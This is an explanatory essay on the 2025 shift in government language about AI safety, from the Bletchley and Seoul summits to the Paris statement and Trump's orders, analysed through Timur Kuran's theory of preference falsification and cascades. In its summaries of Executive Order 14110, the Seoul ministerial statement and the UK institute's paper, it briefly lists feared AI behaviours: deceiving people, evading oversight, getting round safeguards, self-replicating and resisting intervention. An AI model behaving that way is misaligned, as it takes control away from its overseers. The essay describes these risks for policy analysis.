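# The 2025 government retreat from AI safety language and the theory of preference falsification

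## What had governments said about AI safety before 2025, and what is preference falsification?

In November 2023, at a summit in England, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". By February 2025 many of the same governments had largely stopped warning of such harm, and their ministers talked instead about opportunity, growth and national security.

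There are ordinary explanations for this change. Elections brought in new people. Some officials may have changed their minds, others may never have worried much, and some of the work may have continued under a different name. A less obvious explanation draws on the work of the economist Timur Kuran, who studies why people hide what they think. In this explanation, officials were still worried but found that saying so could now hurt them, and each one who fell silent made it easier for the next to do the same. Whether that happened is an open question, and answering it requires careful use of Kuran's terms and a record of what governments had said and done before the change.

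### Saying one thing and thinking another

A person's private preference is the view she would express if no one could hold it against her, as in a secret ballot, and her public preference is the view she expresses in front of others. Kuran's 1995 book defines preference falsification as "the selection of a public preference that differs from one's private preference" (quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*). People do it because they feel social or political pressure.

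The standard example of preference falsification, from Kuran's *Private Truths, Public Lies*, is a dinner guest who finds the food bland but tells the host she is enjoying it. Suppose there are eight such guests. The first praises the stew to be polite. The second was about to ask for the salt, but hears the praise and joins in, so the third would have to contradict two people. By dessert all eight have complimented the stew, and none knows that the other seven were pretending. This is a cascade, in which each person's change of public position leads the next person to change theirs. Kuran is best known for describing cascades in the opposite direction, in which a few people speak up, others take courage, and a government that looked secure falls, as several did in Eastern Europe in 1989. If officials hid their concern about AI one after another, that would be a reverse cascade, ending in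 silence. Kuran's formal model specifies when a cascade starts and where it stops.

Kuran distinguishes preference falsification from self-censorship, which is keeping quiet. An official who drops catastrophic risk from her speeches is censoring herself. She falsifies her preferences if she tells an audience that the danger was always exaggerated while privately believing the opposite. A retreat could contain a good deal of both. These terms need care when applied to governments, because only people have private preferences. A government's ministers, advisers and civil servants may disagree with one another, and they come and go.

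Another guest likes bland food. She gives the same compliment as the others and means it, so the host can't tell from the compliment alone whether a guest liked the meal.

### Eight days in 2023

Much of the baseline for what governments said about AI safety before 2025 comes from a little over a week in late 2023. In a speech at the Royal Society in London on 26 October, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, warned that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build and that, in "the most unlikely but extreme cases", humanity could lose control of it completely (Sunak 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). He quoted a statement in which hundreds of AI experts placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He also said that people didn't need to lose sleep over this yet, that some experts thought it would never happen, and that Britain would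 not "rush to regulate".

The following week Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the delegations agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. The phrase about catastrophic harm comes from a passage on frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The signatories worried about people deliberately misusing a model and about humans losing control of one because it does not behave as its makers intended. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also named disinformation. They wrote that the danger came partly from nobody fully understanding what these models could do, which made the risks hard to predict.

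The United States and China both agreed to this, as did Britain, France, Germany, India, Japan, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Kenya and Nigeria, among others. New Zealand joined in October 2024. The signatories made modest commitments to build a shared scientific picture of the risks, develop their own policies, support a research network and meet again in 2024. None of them accepted a limit on what its companies could build. The text opened with AI's "enormous global opportunities" and called for "pro-innovation" governance. Ministers who talked about opportunity in 2025 were therefore repeating an existing theme. Evidence of a retreat would be that they had dropped the warnings that used to accompany it.

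The 2023 baseline also has a weakness, because it too consists of public preferences. Sunak told his audience that the easy speech, "the one in my heart", would have been about AI's benefits, and that he was giving the other one because it was the responsible thing to do. Politicians like to present themselves as choosing duty over ease, so the line is poor evidence of what he thought. Social pressure can make people exaggerate concern as well as hide it. If voicing concern earned a leader some standing in November 2023, some of those who voiced it may have felt less of it than they let on, and their later silence would have been closer to their real views.

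### What Biden's order required of developers

The Bletchley Declaration was not binding. Two days before the summit opened, President Joe Biden had signed a binding order, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), published in the Federal Register. Its eight principles covered safety and security, innovation and competition, support for workers, civil rights, consumer protection, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and American leadership abroad.

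The part with the most force was a duty to report. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence, and applied it to companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These were models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), useful across a wide range of tasks, and good at something that seriously threatens security or public health, or easy to modify so that they would be. The order gives three examples of such threats: helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automating powerful cyberattacks; and escaping human control through deception. Companies had to tell the government about

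- the training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it against intruders;
- who owned and held the model's weights, the file of parameters that anyone would need to run it, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and what the company had done about them.

Until the federal government issued guidance on testing, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run relating to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, or a model's ability to copy itself. These provisions did not require companies to run any tests.

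In the meantime, developers had to report any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if they trained it mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second had to report those as well. Such a cluster running at full capacity would reach 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days.

These duties did not stop a company from training or releasing a model once it had filed its report. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to a note in the U.S. Code (*15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*). In a replacement order (Federal Register, 2025), he told officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked one.

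### What the Seoul summit added

Britain and South Korea held the second summit in May 2024. In the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), the leaders of ten countries and the European Union called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals". The same eleven had met AI companies at the first summit, at Bletchley, for a session on testing, recorded in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Safety had been in the name of that summit six months earlier, and in Seoul it was still a goal, but one of three. The leaders also looked forward to the next meeting, in France, which already had the title "AI Action Summit". The language had begun to shift away from safety before 2025, while Biden and Sunak were both still in office.

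Governments became more specific about the dangers themselves, though. The day after the leaders' declaration, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union issued the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The statement described how a model could pose a severe risk, either by giving meaningful help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons or by evading human oversight. It might evade oversight by getting round its safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or replicating itself without permission. The ministers planned to work out thresholds at which such risks would be severe without mitigation, and aimed to have proposals ready before the French summit. The UK government, as a host, opened its closing release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, with this work.

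That makes Seoul a better benchmark than Bletchley, because ministers had named a specific piece of safety work and a date for it. But fewer influential governments backed it. China attended the ministers' session but did not join the agreement (MLex, 2024). Brazil and Ireland, which were both at Bletchley, are also missing from the list, while Mexico and New Zealand are on it.

Sixteen companies made promises of their own at Seoul, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese firm Zhipu.ai. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each would publish a framework explaining how it measured the risks of its frontier models and which risks it would consider intolerable. If a company could not keep the risks below its thresholds, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The promises were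 voluntary. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher Britain had asked to lead an international scientific report on the risks, welcomed the promises and said regulation would obviously have to accompany them.

### Why governments founded safety institutes

In his October speech, Sunak had complained that only the companies building AI models were testing them for safety, and said governments should not leave them "marking their own homework". He announced the AI Safety Institute (AISI), a public body that could do the testing itself. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government argued that outsiders could not verify the companies' results, that some national security tests needed secret knowledge only governments had, and that ministers could not write sensible rules for a technology they did not understand.

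The institute grew out of an existing taskforce, with an initial £100 million in funding, and its mission was to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI. It was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe, and had no say in whether a company released a model. Ministers promised to maintain its annual funding for the rest of the decade, provided it could show it was still needed.

The American institute followed within days. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced it in *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023) and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal body for technical standards. Its staff would evaluate the most advanced models, develop standards for testing them and for authenticating AI-generated content, and support the department's work under Biden's order. Part of its purpose therefore depended on an order that the next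 president could withdraw. A year later, the department also had an AI safety consortium of about 280 members.

Japan and Singapore had set up institutes by the time of the Seoul summit, as the UK government noted there. In the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the leaders at Seoul agreed to coordinate this work, which led to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. TIME listed Australia, Canada, France, Kenya and South Korea among its members, alongside the four countries already mentioned. The technical side of the project was still expanding when the network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, after Trump had won the presidential election but before he took office. For that meeting, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced the findings of a first joint testing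 exercise, a common statement on assessing risks, and more than $11 million for research on synthetic content (AI-made images, sound and text).

### How much the word "safety" covered

Before the Bletchley summit, the UK government acknowledged in its *AI Safety Summit introduction* that AI safety had no universally agreed definition, and it settled on preventing and mitigating harms from AI. The institute's founding paper defined the term just as broadly, to include physical, psychological, social and economic harms, whether they were deliberate or accidental and whether they affected one person or the whole world. Officials used the one term for very different worries.

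| Text | Misuse | Loss of control | Social harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack | Evading human control by deception | Discrimination, fraud, privacy, lost jobs |
| Bletchley Declaration (November 2023) | Cybersecurity, biotechnology | Models that do not follow human intent | Bias, privacy, disinformation |
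| British institute's founding paper (November 2023) | Cybercrime, weapons, disinformation campaigns | Deceiving operators, self-replication, resisting intervention | Bias, psychological harm, damage to democracy |
| Seoul ministers' statement (May 2024) | Chemical and biological weapons | Evading oversight, self-replication | Privacy, human rights, unequal access to benefits |

An official could stop talking about some AI risks while continuing to address others. A government that stops discussing bias but still tests whether AI can help with biological weapons has narrowed its agenda, perhaps because its voters or ministers never cared about the rest. Dropping loss of control over AI while keeping cyberattacks on the agenda is much more relevant to whether anyone was hiding a fear of catastrophe.

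The British government's use of "AI security" changed between 2023 and 2025. In its 2023 glossary, the term meant protecting AI systems from attackers who might damage them or steal from them, while weapons and cybercrime came under "safety". When ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, they used "security" to cover weapons and crime too, so some safety work could continue unchanged under the new name.

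### Words, policies and technical work

Governments had addressed AI safety through speeches and declarations, through policy such as Biden's reporting requirements, and through technical work such as the model testing done at institutes few voters had heard of. A government can retreat from any one of these without changing the others. A president can cancel an order in a day while the testing continues, and a minister can keep giving grave speeches while the budget for the work shrinks. The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, still describes its purpose as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI.

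Preference falsification concerns the gap between what officials think and what they are willing to say, so it is primarily a claim about words. The other two kinds of evidence matter because they are harder to fake. If ministers went quiet about losing control of AI while their institutes kept studying it, they may have been hiding their concern, or they may only have wanted a more appealing label for the work. If they also stopped the studies, either they no longer thought the studies were worth funding, or the pressure on them was strong enough to change what they funded as well as what they said.

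## What did governments say and do differently in 2025?

The US government cancelled a policy before it changed its language. On 20 January 2025, the day he took office, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 and its reporting duties, along with 77 other orders and memoranda, in a single order. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) cited diversity programmes, open borders and climate policy as the reasons, and mentioned AI only in the title of Biden's order. Trump was revoking his predecessor's policies in bulk and may not have considered the dangers of AI at all, so the revocation reveals little about what he or his advisers thought of them.

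Three days later, Trump signed a replacement order on AI, *Executive Order 14179* (2025). It made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. He wanted AI systems free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The order uses the word "safe" only once, when citing the title of the order he had just revoked. He gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan and the budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda on how federal agencies use and buy AI.

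Trump's replacement for Biden's AI order did less than its tone suggests. After the review of work done under Biden's order, agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind only what got in the way of the new policy. The American safety institute kept its old name until June. In March, Trump told the Speaker of the House that the national emergency over malicious cyberattacks, first declared in 2015 and extended by Biden's AI order, would also stay in force.

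### Vance's speech in Paris

The third international AI summit met in Paris on 10 and 11 February, with France and India as co-chairs. Vice President JD Vance, three weeks into office, used his speech to set out the new American position. He said, "I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety," which he described as the title of the conference a couple of years earlier. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity (Vance, 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*).

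He had four points to make:

- American AI would remain the world's best, and other countries should choose America as their partner.
- Excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.
- American AI would stay free of ideological bias and would not become a tool of censorship.
- AI would make workers more productive and would never replace them.

US Vice President JD Vance said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about ..." but by building power plants and chip factories.

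Vance distrusted safety rules. He argued that the companies asking for them most insistently are often already ahead in the market, so a government should check whether a rule would protect the public or the incumbent. That is a fair question about any industry that asks to be regulated, but it concerns the companies' motives, and a company can have selfish reasons for warning about a real danger.

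He did not deny that AI might be dangerous. Towards the end he described holding a sabre that had belonged to Lafayette, the French general who fought in the American Revolution. He said such weapons are dangerous in the wrong hands and tools of liberty in the right ones, and he placed AI among "things that could be conceived of as dangerous". Safety concerns would not all "go out the window", he said, "but focus matters". The dangers he described came from authoritarian governments, which might steal American technology or use AI for surveillance and propaganda, and he promised to stop them. He never mentioned accidents, or a model that its makers could not control.

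Vance also warned his hosts that some foreign governments were reportedly thinking of "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and that America "cannot and will not accept that". He complained by name about two European laws, the Digital Services Act, which governs online content, and the GDPR, which protects personal data. His warning implicitly applied to the AI rules that European officials were drafting.

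The policy researcher Miles Brundage wrote in *Emergency blog post* that the main themes were roughly what people had expected, including the hostility to overregulation and the stress on AI's benefits. Vance had already left when Emmanuel Macron, the French president, gave his closing address. Macron also favoured cutting red tape, the German broadcaster DW reported, but he said that people would need regulation if they were to trust AI.

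### What the Paris statement contained

The AI Action Summit's main document, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), mostly concerns access to AI and its effects on economies. The signatories wanted to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, prevent a few firms from dominating the market, and make AI waste less energy. Nine countries, including France, Germany, India and Kenya, founded a platform to support AI projects in the public interest. The signatories also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, to be run with the International Energy Agency, and planned a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs.

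One of the six paragraphs, the fifth, is about safety. The signatories wrote that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their part in international cooperation, and noted companies' voluntary commitments. The only risk they promised to keep addressing was to "information integrity", roughly the risk of disinformation. They did not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

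At Seoul, ministers had aimed to have their proposals on severe-risk thresholds ready before the Paris summit. The Paris statement contains no thresholds or proposals for them, and it sets no new date. Officials may have continued the work elsewhere, but the leaders did not report on it at the summit.

All 27 members of the European Union had voted to endorse the statement by the evening of 6 February, five days before Vance spoke, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). His speech cannot by itself explain why the text was so thin, because most of the people who drafted and approved it did so before he spoke. If American pressure shaped the wording, it did so during the negotiations.

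### Bletchley and Paris, word by word

Counting particular words gives a rough measure of how far the two texts differ. The figures below cover the body of each document, excluding titles, footnotes and lists of signatories. That leaves about 1,135 words in the Bletchley Declaration, in the version on the UK government's website, and about 790 in the Paris statement. The count for "risk" includes "risks" and "risk-based", the count for "opportunity" includes "opportunities", and the count for "safety" excludes "safe".

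| Word | Bletchley, November 2023 | Paris, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| safety | 12 | 4 |
| risk | 18 | 1 |
| catastrophic | 1 | 0 |
| frontier | 8 | 0 |
| misuse | 2 | 0 |
| opportunity | 3 | 1 |
| inclusive | 6 | 4 |

Adjusted for length, "safety" appeared about half as often in Paris, and "risk" about a twelfth as often. Two of the four uses of "safety" are in the sentence praising Bletchley and Seoul, so they refer mostly to the work of earlier summits. "Frontier" disappeared. At Bletchley governments had singled out the most capable models as especially dangerous, but in Paris they wrote about AI as if small and very powerful systems raised broadly the same problems.

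Vance had come to talk about opportunity, but the bottom two rows show that the word is rarer in the Paris statement than in the Bletchley Declaration. "Inclusive", which is in the Paris title, occurs at about the same rate in both. The Paris signatories dropped the warnings without adding more language about AI's benefits.

Word counts don't capture tone. Vance said "safety" five times in his speech, mostly to dismiss it, while the Paris statement used the word four times. The counts also depend on a meeting's purpose. Britain had called the Bletchley summit to discuss the dangers of frontier models, while France had organised a meeting on jobs, energy, public services and much else, and any statement covering so many subjects would have had less room for catastrophic risks. The counts show that public warnings shrank but not why, since a delegation could have been just as worried as in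 2023 and still have signed a text that barely mentioned those risks.

### Who signed, and who refused

The first published list of signatories has 58 country entries, but Estonia appears twice, so the true figure was 57. More signed in the following days, and by 13 February Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) put the total at 61, not counting the European Union and the African Union Commission. China, India, Japan and Brazil signed, as did several research bodies and campaign groups. Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models, was the only company on the first list, and none of the sixteen firms that had made safety promises at Seoul were on it.

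Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, 22 were on that list. They are the most interesting group to check for a change of public position, because they signed a warning of catastrophic harm in 2023 and then a text without one. But they did not retract the warning, and no Paris signatory declared that the earlier fears had been exaggerated. In Kuran's terms, leaving a worry out of a joint statement is at most self-censorship, and it may be less than that, since governments sign many statements that omit things they care about.

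The six missing countries were Britain, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United States. Only the British and American absences attracted much attention. The American government gave no official reason, but the Law Gazette, a magazine for British solicitors, said Vance's speech gave a fair idea of its views. The article concluded that the two governments had refused for "apparently contrary reasons".

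Britain partly explained its refusal to sign. A government spokesperson said that ministers agreed with much of the statement but felt it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not do enough on "harder questions around national security", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) reported that the prime minister's office also said the text did not reflect British policy on "opportunity and security", and denied that the decision was connected to the American one. Britain did sign separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit.

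### Why a refusal is weak evidence

Britain hosted the first AI safety summit but, like the Trump administration, declined to sign the third summit's statement. At first sight this looks like a retreat, and Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, took roughly that view in *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025).

Refusing to sign the Paris text is evidence of a retreat only if a government that had stopped worrying about AI would be more likely to refuse than one that was still worried. It is hard to see why it would be. The text contained almost nothing about catastrophic risk that an unconcerned government would object to, while a government that cared a great deal might have refused because the text was so thin. Britain's stated complaint was that it did too little on security and governance. Some people who wanted more attention to AI's dangers were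 disappointed too. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a missed opportunity and asked for more urgency about security risks.

None of this shows that the British explanation was true. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. Britain could have signed and then said that it wanted firmer language on national security, as states often do in such cases. Refusing also conveniently kept it from opposing Washington, whether or not anyone planned it that way. The law firm Pinsent Masons suggested that the decision might be "more about rhetoric and signals" to the market and trade partners than a major change of policy. It noted that the Labour government had recently issued a code of practice on AI cybersecurity and had promised legal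 guardrails for the most powerful systems.

In a letter of 24 July to a member of the House of Lords, the minister Baroness Twycross (2025) repeated this explanation almost word for word and said that the government still intended to bring forward AI legislation. Governments repeat their prepared lines whether or not they believe them, so her letter is only slight evidence that the explanation was sincere. Her choice of words is more informative. She hoped that legislation would let Britain "safely realise" the benefits of AI, but she wrote twice of "AI security" and never of "AI safety". Ministers had already renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, a change they announced three days after the summit ended.

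A government's decision to sign or refuse the Paris statement doesn't prove what it believed about AI risk. China signed and Britain did not, for example, but it would be rash to conclude from this which of them was more worried about losing control of a frontier model.

### The European liability proposal

On the day Vance spoke, the European Commission adopted its 2025 work programme, which included a plan to withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive. The timing made it look as though the Commission had given way within hours.

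The Commission made the proposal in September 2022 to help people harmed by AI seek damages. A victim usually has to prove that someone was at fault and that the fault caused the harm, but the evidence may be inside a system that she cannot inspect and that its maker has every reason to keep private. Under the proposal, as the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* explains, courts could order companies to hand over evidence about high-risk systems. In certain cases, courts would also presume that the fault had caused the damage unless the company could show otherwise.

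The Commission said it withdrew the AI Liability Directive because there was "No foreseeable agreement", as quoted in IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*. Axel Voss, the German conservative who was steering the proposal through the European Parliament, blamed industry lobbying. There is some evidence for the Commission's explanation too. Lawmakers had set the proposal aside until they finished the AI Act, Europe's main AI law, and when they returned to it in 2024 they disagreed about whether Europe needed the directive. In May 2025 the parliamentary committee on consumer protection called it premature and unnecessary. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) says that American opposition may have influenced the Commission, but that the proposal's future "did not look so bright before the summit".

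Formal withdrawal took several more months. The Commission approved it on 16 July and published it on 6 October, according to the Council of the European Union's *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025). Officials may have been reacting to Vance, but the process moved at the usual speed of European legislation.

This withdrawal was part of European deregulation, but it was only loosely connected to preventing AI catastrophes. The directive was about who pays after an accident. Better compensation rules would have given companies a reason to be careful, as Verfassungsblog argues, and their absence hurts victims more than businesses. But a politician's position on the directive didn't have to depend on whether they feared an AI catastrophe.

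The mood in Brussels had still changed. Mügge and Saari (2025), in *The EU AI Policy Pivot*, recalled that only eleven months earlier, when lawmakers adopted the AI Act, the European Union had boasted of being a regulatory superpower. By late February it had shelved the liability directive, and enforcement of the Digital Services Act had stalled.

### The American action plan

In July the White House published *Winning the Race*, the plan that Trump had ordered in January. It was partly similar to Vance's speech. In the text reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI policy as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the administration complains about "red tape" and describes Biden's order as the forerunner of onerous rules. It wants federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when they award AI funding, and to limit that funding if the rules might make it less effective. It also asks the government's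 technical standards body to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on managing AI risk.

But the plan also contains a passage that would not have looked out of place at Bletchley. "Today, the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood," it begins, and it goes on to explain that engineers often cannot tell why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behaviour hard to predict. The Bletchley signatories had made much the same point in 2023. To address it, the White House proposed a research programme on three problems:

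- interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model;
- control, which concerns keeping a system within the limits its operators set;
- robustness, meaning resistance to deliberate attempts to make a model fail.

The plan gives the lead to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, working with the renamed safety institute. It also recommends investing in better ways to test models and having federal agencies meet at least twice a year to share what they have learned.

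In the plan's section on national security, the White House wrote that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", and proposed that the government evaluate frontier models for such risks. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, put this section first among the recommendations he found promising, but added that the plan's value would depend on what agencies did with it. The plan also includes biosecurity measures.

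The Trump administration dropped some of the concerns in Biden's order and kept others. It dropped social harms such as misinformation and bias against minorities, and attacked the idea that they belonged in AI policy. It still took cyberattacks and dangerous biology seriously. Biden's order had treated loss of control as a threat that companies must report on, while the 2025 plan presents research on control mainly as a way to make AI dependable enough for defence and other work "where lives are at stake", though the same experiments could serve either purpose.

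Five months after Vance mocked hand-wringing about safety in his Paris speech, his own administration's plan recommended work that many safety researchers wanted. Perhaps officials who were worried about AI kept the work going by not calling it "safety". Or other officials may simply have wanted reliable weapons. We can't tell from the plan alone, because both groups would have written much the same sentences.

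### From New York to Brussels and back to Washington

The administration hardened its position on international rules in the autumn. On 24 September Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science and technology office, told the United Nations Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI or govern it globally. Eighteen months earlier, Biden's diplomats had sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which promoted "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems. The signatories in Paris, by contrast with Kratsios, had recommitted themselves to a global dialogue on AI governance and an international scientific panel, both under the United Nations.

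Still, governments had never agreed to what Kratsios was rejecting, since the Bletchley signatories had left policy to each country. A minister could share every fear expressed at Bletchley and still oppose a world regulator. But the signatories had also promised to "intensify and sustain" cooperation on the risks of frontier models, and the administration was doing little to keep that promise when it spoke at the United Nations mainly about what it would not accept.

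In November a leaked draft showed that the European Commission was considering softening the AI Act after complaints from large technology companies and the American government, according to a Financial Times report cited in *EU considers weakening landmark AI Act amid pressure from Trump* (Nolan, 2025). On 19 November the Commission published its proposal, the Digital Omnibus. The most important change for AI would be to postpone the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and education, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and even later for AI built into products such as medical devices. The Commission said that companies needed technical standards before they could comply, and the standards were late.

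Pressure from Washington partly explains this, but some of the causes were older and European. *Europe Pauses Some AI Regulations* traces the changes to two reports published in 2024, before the American election. In the first, released in April, the former Italian prime minister Enrico Letta argued that Europe's 27 separate national markets stopped its companies from growing as American and Chinese ones could. The second, released in September, called the continent's weak growth an "existential challenge".

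The last major step of the year came in the United States, where Trump signed an order against state AI laws on 11 December. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with laws on that list might lose some federal broadband money. In July, though, the White House had said that it would not interfere with states' rights to pass "prudent laws" that did not unduly restrict innovation. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the laws would remain law unless a court struck them down or Congress overrode them.

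### What was sudden, and what had legal force

The sudden part of the retreat was mostly American. Trump revoked Biden's order when he took office, and Vance gave his Paris speech only 22 days later. Britain also moved fast in the week of the summit, when it refused to sign the statement and renamed its institute. But ministers still promised legislation, so the abrupt change there was mainly in the words Britain used and which countries it sided with.

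Elsewhere the change was more gradual. Safety was the whole subject of the Bletchley summit, one of three goals at Seoul, and a single paragraph of the Paris statement. European politicians had publicly worried about growth since at least the spring of 2024, and the liability directive was in trouble before Vance could have influenced it. A cascade that began with Trump's return to office could have sped up these changes but could not have started them.

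Few of the year's events changed companies' legal obligations. The Bletchley and Paris texts were non-binding, so omitting "catastrophic" from the Paris text removed no legal duty. The speeches by Vance and Kratsios changed no law. The liability directive had never been in force, the Digital Omnibus was still a proposal at the end of the year, and the action plan and the December order consisted of instructions and recommendations to federal agencies. The clear exception is the revocation of 20 January, which removed the American duty to report on the largest models.

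The European Union's legal duties on frontier developers grew during 2025. From 2 August, companies offering new general-purpose models there had to meet requirements under the AI Act, and those with the most capable models had to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include serious accidents and loss of control. The Commission could not impose fines until a year later. Three months after the duties began, it proposed delaying the rules on high-risk systems but left the general-purpose model rules in place.

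## How could a cascade lead people to hide a view they still hold?

Most of what changed in 2025 was what officials said, and people can change what they say without changing their minds. To call the change a cascade, one would have to show that some officials fell silent because others had. Kuran (1989) explained how this kind of dependence works in *Sparks and prairie fires*, a study of revolutions and why they surprise everyone, including their leaders. For example, the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure in September 1977, sixteen months before he went into exile. The following spring, Ayatollah Khomeini, who soon replaced him, told close associates that the Shah would survive.

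Kuran argued that many Iranians had hidden their dislike of the Shah while the opposition looked weak. When a few stopped hiding it, others found it safer to do the same. The same mathematics can describe a reverse cascade, in which people stop saying what they think.

### The price of a public position

Kuran imagines a country with two parties. One is in government and wants a social order that he labels 0, and the other wants an order labelled 1. Everybody outside the two leaderships has a private preference, x, somewhere between 0 and 1, and chooses a public preference, y. What a person gets out of her choice has two parts:

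V = R(y) + N(y|x)

R is reputational utility, which is what she gains or loses because other people know her position. It might be a promotion, a friendship or a visit from the police. R rises with the share of people on the same side, because members of a large movement can do more for one another. N is the utility of integrity, which is greatest when her public preference matches her private one and shrinks as the gap between them widens.

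V does not include how much she would enjoy living under the new order. One person among millions can hardly affect which party wins, so Kuran assumes that she takes the outcome as given and considers only how much her own words will hurt her. For simplicity, he also assumes that staying neutral is never the best choice, so everyone ends up backing one party or the other.

She therefore compares two sums. Let S be the share of people she expects to back the opposition, which leaves 1 − S for the government. Let f and F be the reputations that the government's side and the opposition's side can offer, and write N as a function of how closely her words match her views. Then

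- backing the government gives her f(1 − S) + N(1 − x);
- backing the opposition gives her F(S) + N(x).

As S grows, the opposition's sum gains on the government's. Her threshold is the value of S at which the two are equal.

An example with invented numbers, since Kuran gives none, shows how these payoffs create a threshold. Suppose complete honesty is worth ten points, and each side's reputation is worth ten points multiplied by its share of the population. A clerk with a private preference of 0.8 would like change quite a lot. She gets 8 points of integrity from backing the opposition and 2 from backing the government. If nobody else is in opposition, backing the government brings her another 10 points, for a total of 12 against 8, so she publicly supports it. Once more than 20 per cent of people have joined the opposition, she joins too. Her neighbour, at 0.3, mildly prefers things as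 they are. He joins the opposition only when its share passes 70 per cent, and he then hides his continuing preference for the old government.

The integrity term distinguishes Kuran's theory from an earlier one by the economist Gordon Tullock, in which people join a revolution as soon as they would gain more from joining than from staying loyal. The Shah's supporters deserted him at different times, and some stayed loyal at great risk even after he had fallen, presumably because they sincerely supported him. Kuran argues that if Tullock were right, they would all have deserted him at the same time.

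### Where a cascade starts and where it stops

What a population will do depends on how many people hold each private preference as well as on individual thresholds. The share of people expected to be in opposition determines who would find it worthwhile to join, and those people make up the actual share. In one of Kuran's examples, people expect 70 per cent of the population to be in opposition, but only those with private preferences above 0.5 would then join, and they make up just 20 per cent. People therefore lower their expectations, and keep lowering them until the expected share reaches zero.

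When the expected share and the actual share agree, nobody has a reason to move, and the population is in equilibrium. After a small disturbance, people return to a stable equilibrium but move further and further away from an unstable one, so an unstable equilibrium works as a tipping point.

Kuran then changes his example so that more people privately want change. There are now three equilibria, with 0, 50 and 80 per cent of people in opposition, and the middle one is an unstable tipping point. If some incident persuades people that 40 per cent are in opposition, fewer than that will join, and the movement dwindles to nothing. If it persuades them that 60 per cent are, the movement grows to 80 per cent. If the opposition can also reward its followers better, perhaps with money from abroad, the tipping point drops to 20 per cent, and everyone joins once the movement passes it.

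| What Kuran changes | Share in opposition before any cascade | Tipping share | Share after a cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the starting case) | 0 | none | no cascade possible |
| More people privately want change | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| The opposition's rewards also improve | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Private desire for change then grows again | 0 | 0.15 | 1 |
| Or the opposition's rewards improve again instead | 0, but people no longer stay there | none | 1 |
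| Rewards improve greatly, with private views as in the starting case | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1 |

The countries in the first four rows have no open opposition, even though a fifth of the population in the fourth country wants change as strongly as anyone can.

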